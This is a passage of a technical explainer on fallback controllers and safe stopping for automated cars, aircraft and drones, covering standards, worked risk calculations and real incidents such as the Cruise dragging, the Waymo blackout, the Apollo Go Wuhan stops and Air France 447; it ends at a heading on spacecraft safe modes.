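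Engineers can allow for some of this by assuming that the model's errors stay within a limit. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) lists versions of Simplex that estimate model errors during operation or tolerate network delays up to a fixed maximum. An error or delay beyond the assumed limit still voids the guarantee, and an AI controller may reach such conditions if its training never penalised them.

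The monitor can also misjudge the current situation. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of common-cause failure, in which a filter may fail together with the planner because both use the same corrupted camera images or map. If a dirty lens makes an obstacle 10 metres away look 20 metres away, the AI keeps driving and the monitor allows it. Under F3269, the recovery function may use only checked data, but a consistency check can miss an error that affects all the sensors alike. A fallback is therefore more robust if it needs fewer sensors than the AI. The monitor also needs its own sensor, as a plant's shutdown system does.

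Adding caution to cover all these errors causes needless switching. F3269 recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing *chatter*, in which control passes rapidly back and forth between the AI and the fallback. A latch can prevent chatter by keeping the fallback in control until the system meets a separate condition for release, but it also keeps the AI out of use for longer after each false alarm.

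*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a way to limit false alarms. At each step, the filter tries random sequences of future commands and intervenes only when safe ones are unlikely to exist. Suppose 1 percent of the sequences following the AI's command would be safe. A filter that tried 500 at random would have about a 0.7 percent chance of missing all the safe ones and intervening needlessly. At ten checks a second, it would still raise a false alarm about every 14 seconds on average while the vehicle remained in that situation.

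## Automated vehicles: where and how a car may come to rest

A car's fallback can stop within seconds and stay stopped, whereas an aircraft's has to keep flying. The difficulty is where to stop, because a stationary car in the fast lane of a motorway is safe only if every approaching driver notices it in time.

J3016, SAE International's vocabulary for automated driving, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition" that makes a crash less likely when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), adopts this definition. Either a person or the *automated driving system* can bring the car to this condition.

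A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is what the driving system does to reach that condition. A car can crash during the manoeuvre, and it can also reach the condition by luck. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up in a good place.

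The manoeuvre should stop the car in the safest way achievable, which may not be the quickest. ISO allows the car to break traffic rules in the process. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal driving by itself. If a failure disables the driving system completely, a separate vehicle function, the *failure mitigation strategy*, has to bring the car to a controlled stop.

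### Straight, in lane or on the shoulder

ISO distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder. The simplest lane stop is the *straight stop*, in which the car brakes without following the road. In an *in-lane stop*, it also steers to stay between the lane markings. The first part of the standard sets detailed requirements only for these two, and a draft second part covers stops on the shoulder. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs roughly the following.

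| Manoeuvre | Steering | Sensors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Enough to keep the car stable | A view ahead | Brakes for 7 seconds |
| In-lane stop | Able to follow a bend | Also the car's position in its lane | Brakes and steering for 7 seconds |
| Shoulder stop, two lanes away | Able to change lanes | Also the sides, the rear and the shoulder | Motor, brakes and steering for 17 seconds |

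A car that brakes in a straight line can leave its lane. On a bend with a radius of 1 kilometre, a car that brakes this way for 96 metres ends up 4.7 metres to the side of the lane's path. This is wider than a motorway lane, so the car stops in the next lane or off the road.

Whether a car should stop in its lane or on the shoulder therefore depends on what has failed. A car that has lost its steering can only stop in a straight line. One that can't detect traffic to its right can still follow its lane but shouldn't cross traffic to reach a shoulder on that side. If the main power supply fails, the backup battery has to last more than twice as long to reach the shoulder as to stop in the lane.

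### The lane or the shoulder

The times in the table assume braking at 4 m/s², a deceleration that also appears in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment to draft United Nations rules on automated driving. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the car stops in

v²/(2b) = 27.8²/8 = 96 metres

If it first crosses two lanes at 5 seconds each, it travels another 278 metres. The whole manoeuvre then takes about 374 metres.

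During those extra 10 seconds, a faulty car crosses the paths of other cars. Stopping in the lane avoids this but moves the risk to the drivers behind. A driver at 100 km/h who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate needs 152 metres to stop. If a bend, a crest or a lorry hides the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, the driver has to brake harder or swerve.

Suppose that 1,500 cars an hour use the lane and that one in 100,000 hits the stopped car. In half an hour, 750 cars pass, and the expected number of collisions is 0.0075. Going to the shoulder is then better if it adds less than a 0.75 percent chance of a collision, leaving aside how severe each collision would be and the smaller risk on the shoulder itself. If the car would be stopped in the lane for two hours, the threshold rises to 3 percent. A car with all its sensors working should be able to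 change lanes with a risk well below either threshold, but one that has lost much of its sensing may not. The driving system also has to choose before the wait for help is known.

*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) compared how other vehicles are affected when a faulty car brakes in its lane and when it moves out of the lane before braking. The remaining traffic took longer to close up again when the car braked in its lane.

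At 50 km/h the stopping distance is only 24 metres, and drivers in towns are used to going around stationary vehicles. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider a lane stop less critical on slower roads than on a motorway, where they say there should be a strong incentive to move the car. They also stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky option the car had at the time and need not be a safe state.

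### Getting the car moving again

A stop in a bad place would matter less if somebody could move the car quickly. Usually a remote operator has to do this, seeing the scene mainly through the stranded car's own sensors. Kröger and Brettin point out that trying to move the car can make things worse, because the connection may drop halfway or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Even a successful move can confuse drivers who expect the car to stay where it is.

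European rules allow a fully automated car to leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules on how the car should rejoin traffic, and no rules at all for a car whose fault persists. They listed almost 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and worked through five of them in brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. They showed that the cases differ but did not estimate how often each occurs.

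Sometimes the operator's only options are staying put and moving, and both are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping automated cars off roads where this could happen, so that a car drives only where it can reach an acceptable stopping place. An aircraft that stores an escape path before each stretch of flight follows the same principle. For cars, this restriction would exclude many bridges, tunnels and elevated roads, unless the car could keep driving safely to the end of them after a fault.

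### Whether the definition needs a floor

In an essay published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that J3016 lets a driving system's poor design determine the standard it must meet. Under J3016, the minimal risk condition varies with the type and extent of the failure, including failures of the driving system itself. If a system has no backup sensors and stops in the fast lane after losing its main ones, the stop still qualifies as a minimal risk condition.

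Smith would define two conditions. The *attainable* condition is the best a particular driving system can achieve, given any faults in the system, the vehicle or the road. The *expected* condition is what a working driving system should achieve in the same vehicle on the same road.

| Event | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
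| A blizzard blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

A car that can no longer see after hitting a deer should still stop in its lane, because trying to reach the shoulder would be worse. But Smith wants people to call that stop a failure of the driving system. The proposed minimum requirement is that a car be expected to come to rest outside any active traffic lane unless the vehicle or its surroundings make that impossible.

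A minimum standard for the minimal risk condition also matters for the levels of automation in J3016. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system issues a request. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If any stop the system can manage counts as a minimal risk condition, every car that stops when its driver fails to respond is level 4, and there is no longer a separate level 3.

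Smith concedes that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either, especially in a car designed for automation from the start. The minimum standard also leaves a gap that Smith does not discuss. On an elevated road without a shoulder, the surroundings prevent the car from leaving its lane, so stopping in the lane would meet the standard even though the company chose to drive there. Kröger and Brettin's restriction on where cars may drive would close that gap.

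The term *minimal risk condition* is changing. In December 2025, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* said that J3016 might soon use *mitigated risk condition* instead, and called this unfortunate. Draft UN rules already use the new term. It is more accurate for a car stopped in a motorway lane, where the risk is hardly minimal. But almost any stop mitigates some risk, so without a minimum safety requirement the new term is even weaker than the old one.

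### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

Leaving the lane is sometimes the wrong choice. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged the person 20 feet (about 6 metres), according to Gioino (2026) in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

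Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side impact. Here the car had already stopped, which was the better state, and it moved again because it had not detected the person under it. Smith's floor can cover this case, since a person under the car is part of the surroundings and means the car must not move. The controller still has to detect the person, so after any collision the car should stay where it is until its sensors or a human can confirm that no one is underneath.

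*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the dragging was not fully disclosed at first. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

### Waymo: too many cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In a blog post that Smith quotes, the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a remote employee a request to confirm that its choice was safe. With so many signals out at once, these requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

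A modest overload can cause long delays. Suppose the employees can answer 100 requests an hour and normally get 60. If an outage raises requests to 150 an hour, the backlog grows by 50 an hour. After two hours, a car that asks for help waits an hour for a reply. Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may need help too, which adds to the queue, and staff may have to free the cars in a particular order.

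According to Gioino, Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 robotaxis blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that police and other responders had to move the cars themselves and had become "a default roadside assistance". Waymo has since updated its software.

The driving software evidently handled most of those 7,000 crossings. The confirmation check was an extra precaution, and it works well when a single signal fails. Smith had already argued that a system arguably belongs in level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not.

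### Apollo Go: a hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police.

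*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how passenger Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app showed the trip as still active, and customer service did not answer. After about 30 minutes, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. The 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped robotaxis.

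The police attributed the stops to a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than had a fault in their driving software. Lu's account fits this, because a car that could still leave the carriageway had working steering and motor. A July commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the lost connection triggered a minimal-risk stop, but gives no source. Baidu had published neither the cause nor its fixes by early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). By then passengers could book rides again in some outlying districts.

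If Zhu is right, most of the cars were mechanically able to reach a safer place, so by Smith's standard the driving systems failed even though every car stopped. One fault would also have both caused the stops and cut off the remote operators who were supposed to resolve them, a common-cause failure like a plant fault that disables both the controller and the shutdown system. More operators would not have helped while the connection was down.

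### What other stopping incidents add

The survey by Tandon and colleagues, published in June 2026, lists eleven public reports of automated vehicles that stopped badly or responded badly to people. It sorts them by whether the weakness lay in perceiving the situation (five reports), planning a response (six) or controlling the vehicle (seven). Many fall under two headings.

Severe weather in Austin led several cars to pull over, as designed, but they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In San Francisco's North Beach, about ten robotaxis stopped together and blocked the narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. Each of these cars may have lowered its own crash risk while increasing the danger to other people.

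The table can't show how common such incidents are. Five of its entries come from a single hearing, one concerns a delivery robot, and nobody has counted the stops that went well. Tandon and colleagues assigned the categories from public descriptions, without the companies' data, so the tallies give little guidance on what engineers should fix first.

Their main proposal is that cars should work better with people, for instance by recognising a police officer's gestures, understanding spoken instructions and accepting guidance from remote staff. This would help at an emergency scene. But in Wuhan, remote guidance probably depended on the connection that had failed, so a person standing next to a car also needs some way to get it out of the road.

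### The rules that followed

China suspended new permits for automated vehicles in April 2026 after a Baidu outage, at least the second such pause to follow an incident involving the company, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The suspension kept companies from enlarging their fleets or starting in new cities. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and that some cities then began issuing permits again. The government has not disclosed the cause of the outage, so other companies can't check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

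A mandatory Chinese standard, still in draft, addresses the likely cause. According to 数智研究社, it would require the driving system to handle the situation with its on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that just stopped where it was might still comply, depending on how regulators interpret a reasonable response.

The United States has no federal law on the safety of automated vehicles. On 8 July 2026 its road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless systems that their vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. NHTSA called these failures a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It summoned the developers to meetings by the end of July and threatened enforcement, but set no technical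 requirement.

California's rules for first responders are more specific. Under Assembly Bill 1777, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can require a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Cars also need a two-way voice link so that responders can speak to the company's staff. Both measures would have been useful at the Austin shooting, but they work only if the company can still reach its cars, so they probably would not have helped in Wuhan.

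In June 2026 a UN forum for vehicle standards approved two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and the other is a global technical regulation that also suits other regulatory systems. The UN Regulation, draft No. 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries concerned six months to object, and the draft fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

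According to the meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulations rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's safety management, its written argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road. What companies must report therefore matters. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from the engineers' association, pointed out that the draft required no report when a car reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. Under that wording, stopping in a traffic lane could count as a successful stop.

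### One car stopping and a hundred

There is a good case for stopping as the default. It needs the fewest working parts, so engineers can make it very reliable. A stationary car can't run anybody over, and if the sensors may be faulty, there is little reason to rely on them for another 10 seconds of lane changes. Testers can also check a straight stop much more thoroughly than a drive to a safe place, which may involve any road layout and any traffic.

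This case assumes that stops are rare and separate. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops in a traffic lane once in 1,000 days, the fleet has about one stop a day, or 365 a year. With ten recovery crews that each need half an hour per car, stopped cars block lanes for a total of about 180 hours a year.

Now suppose that the cars stop only when a shared fault halts 365 of them together, once a year. The ten crews need more than 18 hours to clear them all, and the cars block lanes for a total of about 3,400 hours, nearly 19 times as long as before. Ambulances and the recovery crews have to use the same roads. The number of stops per car is unchanged, so a safety target based on that number would not distinguish the two fleets. Electricity grids have a similar problem when many generators disconnect at the same moment to protect themselves.

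A mass stop can still be the right response. If a software update has left every car unable to recognise pedestrians, all of them should stop at once, even though this causes a traffic jam. If the cars have only lost their connection, they can still detect their surroundings and steer, so each should drive on to a place where it can wait. The default should therefore depend on what has failed. Sending every car to the nearest shoulder isn't enough because, as Kröger and Brettin note, there may not be room for several cars.

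A company that no longer trusts its driving model faces the same decision when it halts the model across a whole fleet. If the danger is not immediate, the company can stop accepting new trips, let passengers get out at suitable places and bring the cars in a few at a time. For an urgent halt, each car would need a second, simpler driving system that can at least leave the traffic lane without the model or a network connection.

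## Aircraft: staying in the air after a failure

Unlike a car, an airliner with a serious fault cannot stop and wait, and over an ocean it may be hours from a runway. Designers therefore make the most important functions fail-operational by installing several *channels*, each with its own sensor and computer, so that the others keep working when one fails.

### How channels outvote a fault

Suppose an aircraft has two airspeed channels, and one reads 275 knots and the other 60. A computer that compares them can tell that something is wrong, but it can't tell which reading is wrong. If a third channel reads 272, the computer can reject the reading of 60, as long as only one channel has failed.

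The Airbus A330 measures airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigation into the loss of Air France flight 447, explains how the flight control computers combine the three speeds:

1. Normally they use the median.
2. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining pair.
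3. If the remaining pair then drift too far apart, they reject both and continue with fewer automatic protections.

When the three airspeed probes read 275, 274 and 272 knots, the computers use the median, 274. If ice blocks the probe reading 274 and its reading drops to 60, the computers reject it and use the average of the other two, 273.5. If a second probe then ices up and reads 180, the computers discard both remaining speeds, including the correct one, because the two readings don't show which is correct.

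Two probes that fail together can cause a worse problem. If they read 60 and 65 knots while the third correctly reads 275, the median is 65 and the correct reading looks like the faulty one. Something similar happened in two of the 13 earlier incidents of unreliable airspeed that BEA studied on A330s and the related A340s. In both, an autopilot was back in control while two wrong speeds agreed with each other.

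Voting among three channels also assumes that a faulty channel sends every computer the same wrong value. If it can send different values to different computers, guaranteeing agreement generally requires four channels.

### Why the channels should differ

Identical channels share design errors, so designers often use different hardware and software for the same job. The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers, and Airbus built the two types differently so that a single programming mistake would be unlikely to disable all five.

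This did not help flight 447, because the computers were working. The three probes were the same model, and ice crystals disturbed all of them within about four seconds. European regulators later ordered airlines using that make of probe to fit another manufacturer's in at least two of the three positions.

Programs developed separately can also fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently from one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and different programmers made mistakes on them.

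Copies of one neural network give the same answer when shown the same image, so a vote among them can catch a broken processor but not a mistake the network has learned. Suppose a network that locates the runway is wrong on one image in 1,000. If three networks made independent errors at that rate, at least two would be wrong on about three images in a million. Three copies of the same network would all be wrong on 1,000 images in a million, the same as one network alone.

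Training three different networks helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and networks trained on the same pictures may all make errors in low sun or on wet tarmac. Engineers would have to measure how often the networks fail together before counting them as redundant. A conventional channel that uses radio signals from the runway is more likely to fail at different times from a network. But with only one network and one conventional channel, the aircraft still needs a third source or a safe default for when the two disagree.

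The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have started with models that stop learning before they enter service. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and monitor whether the aircraft stays within them. In November 2025 the agency proposed turning the guidance into formal specifications. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also distinguishes fixed models from those that keep learning, and recommends gaining experience in lower-risk uses first. Neither the EASA guidance nor the FAA roadmap justifies treating three copies of a network as three independent channels.

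### Landing in fog

Redundancy matters in automatic landing because the aircraft may be seconds from the ground when something fails. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022) defines two kinds of system. After a failure, a *fail-passive* system leaves the aircraft steady and on course but does not complete the landing, so the pilot has to take over. A *fail-operational* system completes the landing with its remaining parts.

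| Autopilots | After one fails | After another fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two, compared with each other | Both disconnect and the pilot takes over | |
| Three, compared with each other | The other two continue | Both disconnect and the pilot takes over |
| Two, each with its own monitor | The other continues | It disconnects and the pilot takes over |

The choice depends on the *decision height*, at which the pilot must abandon the approach unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights. For decision heights of 50 feet (15 metres) or more, EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* (2022) accepts either a fail-passive system or a display that guides the pilot through a manual landing. If the decision height is lower, or there is none, the system must be fail-operational, because the pilot may have too little time or visibility to land by hand.

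Fail-operational systems also have an *alert height*. If a redundant part fails above it, the crew breaks off the approach and climbs away, unless they can continue with a higher decision height. If the part fails below it, they ignore the failure and land. The alert height must be at least 100 feet and should not normally exceed 300 feet.

Continuing with a known failure sounds reckless, but the remaining autopilots have to work for only a few more seconds. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on the usual 3-degree slope descends about 3.8 metres a second, so it is roughly 8 seconds from the runway at 100 feet. Suppose each autopilot fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that either of the two remaining ones fails in those 8 seconds is

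2 × 8 / (3,600 × 10,000) ≈ 0.0000004

or about one in two million. A climb away from the ground in fog would have to be safer than that to be the better choice. From 1,000 feet there is more time for another failure and more room to climb, so breaking off makes sense.

EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) allows a fail-passive system to lose automatic control below the decision height no more than once in 1,000 approaches. For a fail-operational system, total loss of automatic control below the alert height must be "extremely remote", and designers must take special precautions against redundant parts disconnecting at the same time.

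The fail-passive limit is tolerable only because a pilot is ready to take over. At that limit, if pilots mishandled one takeover in 100, they would mishandle one landing or climb in 100,000 approaches. EASA requires that the takeover need no "exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength". To show that a manual climb is safe, manufacturers typically make about ten test climbs, with simulator tests where necessary. Ten successes are too few to show that pilots rarely mishandle the climb, and test pilots know that a system failure is coming. The flights can show that the aircraft can make the climb, but they provide much less evidence of how reliably a surprised crew will fly it.

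### When the fallback is a person: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two co-pilots in the cockpit and the captain resting. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings no longer matched. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

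The crew had far less time than that to correct the problem easily.

| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, and the aircraft starts to roll to the right |
| 11 seconds | A co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, with the nose still too high |
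| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |

A *stall* occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose. The co-pilot at the controls mostly raised it, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed.

Fewer inputs from the co-pilot would have been safer at first. In a simulation for BEA with no co-pilot input, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The official procedure was simply to turn off the automatic guidance, then set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which keep the speed within safe limits even when nobody can measure it. A fallback controller that held those settings and kept the wings level might have kept the aircraft flying safely for the minute or so when the speed readings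 were unreliable, since it would not have needed the Pitot probes.

Instead, the crew had to fly an aircraft that was harder to control and gave misleading guidance. The computers had switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, and the sideways controls responded differently. Guidance bars on the displays disappeared and reappeared several times. For about ten seconds they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the bars probably influenced the co-pilot.

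The stall warning also became confusing. It stopped when the airflow around the aircraft was so abnormal that the computers rejected measurements of it. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to bring back the stall.

When the speed readings recovered, the pilots were still responsible for flying the aircraft, because the autopilot does not re-engage by itself and the control mode remained degraded for the rest of the flight. There is good reason for this, since an autopilot that re-engaged because two iced probes agreed on a wrong speed could be dangerous. But it means a fault lasting under a minute can leave a person in charge for much longer.

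Other crews besides Flight 447's had trouble with this handover. In the 13 earlier incidents, the aircraft all stayed within their safe limits, but BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Four crews had not recognised the situation, so the safe outcomes were weak evidence that the fallback was adequate.

Training had not prepared the crew for surprise. They had practised stalls at low altitude, and unreliable airspeed in a simulator scenario they expected. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that airline pilots followed the stall-recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them than when they anticipated it. A designer who lists "the pilot takes over" as a fallback should therefore estimate how often that fails, using unannounced tests with the same missing instruments and degraded controls that the pilot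 would face.

### Systems that take over from the pilot

Control can also pass from the pilot to software. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Lemoine's *What Exactly Is Auto GCAS?* describes it as flight-control software that uses a digital terrain map. The software continually predicts the path an automatic recovery would take. When that path is about to touch a safety buffer above the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard.

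The height it needs can be estimated from the dive. At 250 m/s and 30 degrees nose-down, an aircraft loses 125 metres of height a second. If rolling upright takes one second and the pull-up then bends the path upwards at about 4 g, the radius of the curve is

r = v²/(4g) = 250²/39.2 ≈ 1,590 metres

and the aircraft loses another r × (1 − cos 30°), or 213 metres, before it is level. The system has to act about 340 metres above the buffer. A warning that gave the pilot three seconds to react would have to sound 375 metres higher, when the pilot might still be diving on purpose.

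Fighter pilots often fly low and steeply, so a system that intervened early would interrupt them constantly, and they might switch it off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* therefore ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers adjusted the predicted paths, recoveries and altitude buffers to protect the aircraft in more situations with fewer needless interventions.

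The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a training flight in which a student lost consciousness in a turn of up to 8.4 g. The F-16 went into a steep descent. A warning would not have helped the unconscious student, but the system recovered the aircraft automatically.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The laboratory attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of the deaths. The saves are strong evidence that the system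 works when needed, but they don't show how often it intervenes needlessly or fails to act.

Auto GCAS needs to fly for only a few seconds before the pilot resumes control, whereas Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, has to finish the flight. A pilot or passenger can activate Autoland by pressing a red button, or it can engage automatically if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot appears incapacitated. It selects an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands.

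Garmin Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) cites an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

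Autoland's radio message wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. They could have switched the system off but left it on because, their employer explained, they faced icing, cloud, mountains and an unexplained pressure loss, and the system was all-or-nothing. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* mentions initial confusion before the pilots decided to monitor the system. Controllers could have planned better if the message had reported only that cabin pressure had fallen and Autoland was flying, the two facts available to the system.

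Autoland is being installed faster than evidence from real emergencies is accumulating. *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA have approved the system on that single-engine aircraft. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, with only one recorded real activation. Confidence in it therefore still has to come from certification tests. Even so, if the pilot is unconscious and no one else can fly, an imperfect automatic landing is far better than none.

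### Drones that lose their link

A drone's remote pilot can take over only while the radio link works, so designers have to choose in advance what the drone will do if the link is lost.

| Behaviour | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | The link is likely to return soon | The battery runs down, or other aircraft need the space |
| Return to the launch point | The route back is clear | Wind, obstacles or a lost satellite signal prevent the return |
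| Land at once | The ground below is empty | The drone comes down on people, a road or water |
| Continue the planned flight | The route is approved and the landing site is ready | The fault that broke the link also affects navigation |

Flying back against the wind can take much longer than flying out. A drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s covers 3 kilometres in 2 minutes with a 10 m/s tailwind. Against the same wind, it moves at only 5 m/s over the ground and takes 10 minutes to return. If it waits for the link until half the battery is gone, it may not get back. The drone should therefore compare its remaining energy with the energy it needs to return, and land at a chosen site while it still can.

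Larger drones share airspace with crewed aircraft, so their lost-link route also has to be predictable. In the United States, a drone that loses its link can transmit transponder code 7400 to alert controllers, who can then clear other traffic from the route its operator filed in advance.

A lost-link routine can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland and flew about 23 miles towards Washington before they regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from starting its programmed return.

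*Flight termination* ends the flight of a drone that is leaving its permitted area or has gone out of control, for example by cutting the motors or opening a parachute. The aim is to protect people elsewhere, even if the drone is lost. Like a plant's shutdown system, a flight termination system must not depend on the main controller, so it needs its own way to stop the motors.

A drone keeps moving after its flight is terminated. Ignoring air resistance, a 10-kilogram drone that loses its motors at 100 metres while flying at 15 m/s falls for about 4.5 seconds, lands 68 metres further on and hits the ground with about 11 kilojoules of energy. A parachute that lowers it at 5 m/s in a 10 m/s wind cuts the impact energy to about 0.6 kilojoules, while the drone drifts 200 metres. The parachute makes a collision with a person less severe but enlarges the area that must be clear.

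European rules for most classes of consumer drone let the manufacturer decide what the drone does when it loses its control link, provided it has a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or end the flight with less effect on other people. For riskier operations, many regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method from an international group of aviation authorities. Operators estimate how many people are below, which aircraft may be nearby and what lies beyond the planned flight area. If a stray drone could reach a crowd or a busy airport, no single failure may carry it past a buffer zone around that area. Operators often meet this condition with an independent flight termination system.

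A drone that loses its link should first follow its lost-link plan, and terminate its flight only if a separate position sensor shows it crossing the limit. If a fleet lost the link once every 100 flying hours and terminated each time, it would drop a drone every 100 hours, although most of them could have flown home. Over a crowd, even terminating only at the limit may be too risky because every falling drone endangers someone, so the operator needs a drone that can keep flying to a clear landing site after a failure.

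## Spacecraft: safe modes that start without a command from Earth

A drone's lost-link plan has to work until the drone lands, usually within the hour, but a spacecraft between planets may have to operate on its own for days because nobody can retrieve it and radio signals take minutes or hours to arrive. Engineers therefore program the spacecraft to put itself into *safe mode*, a minimal configuration that maintains power, temperature and communication.

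### Why help from Earth comes too late

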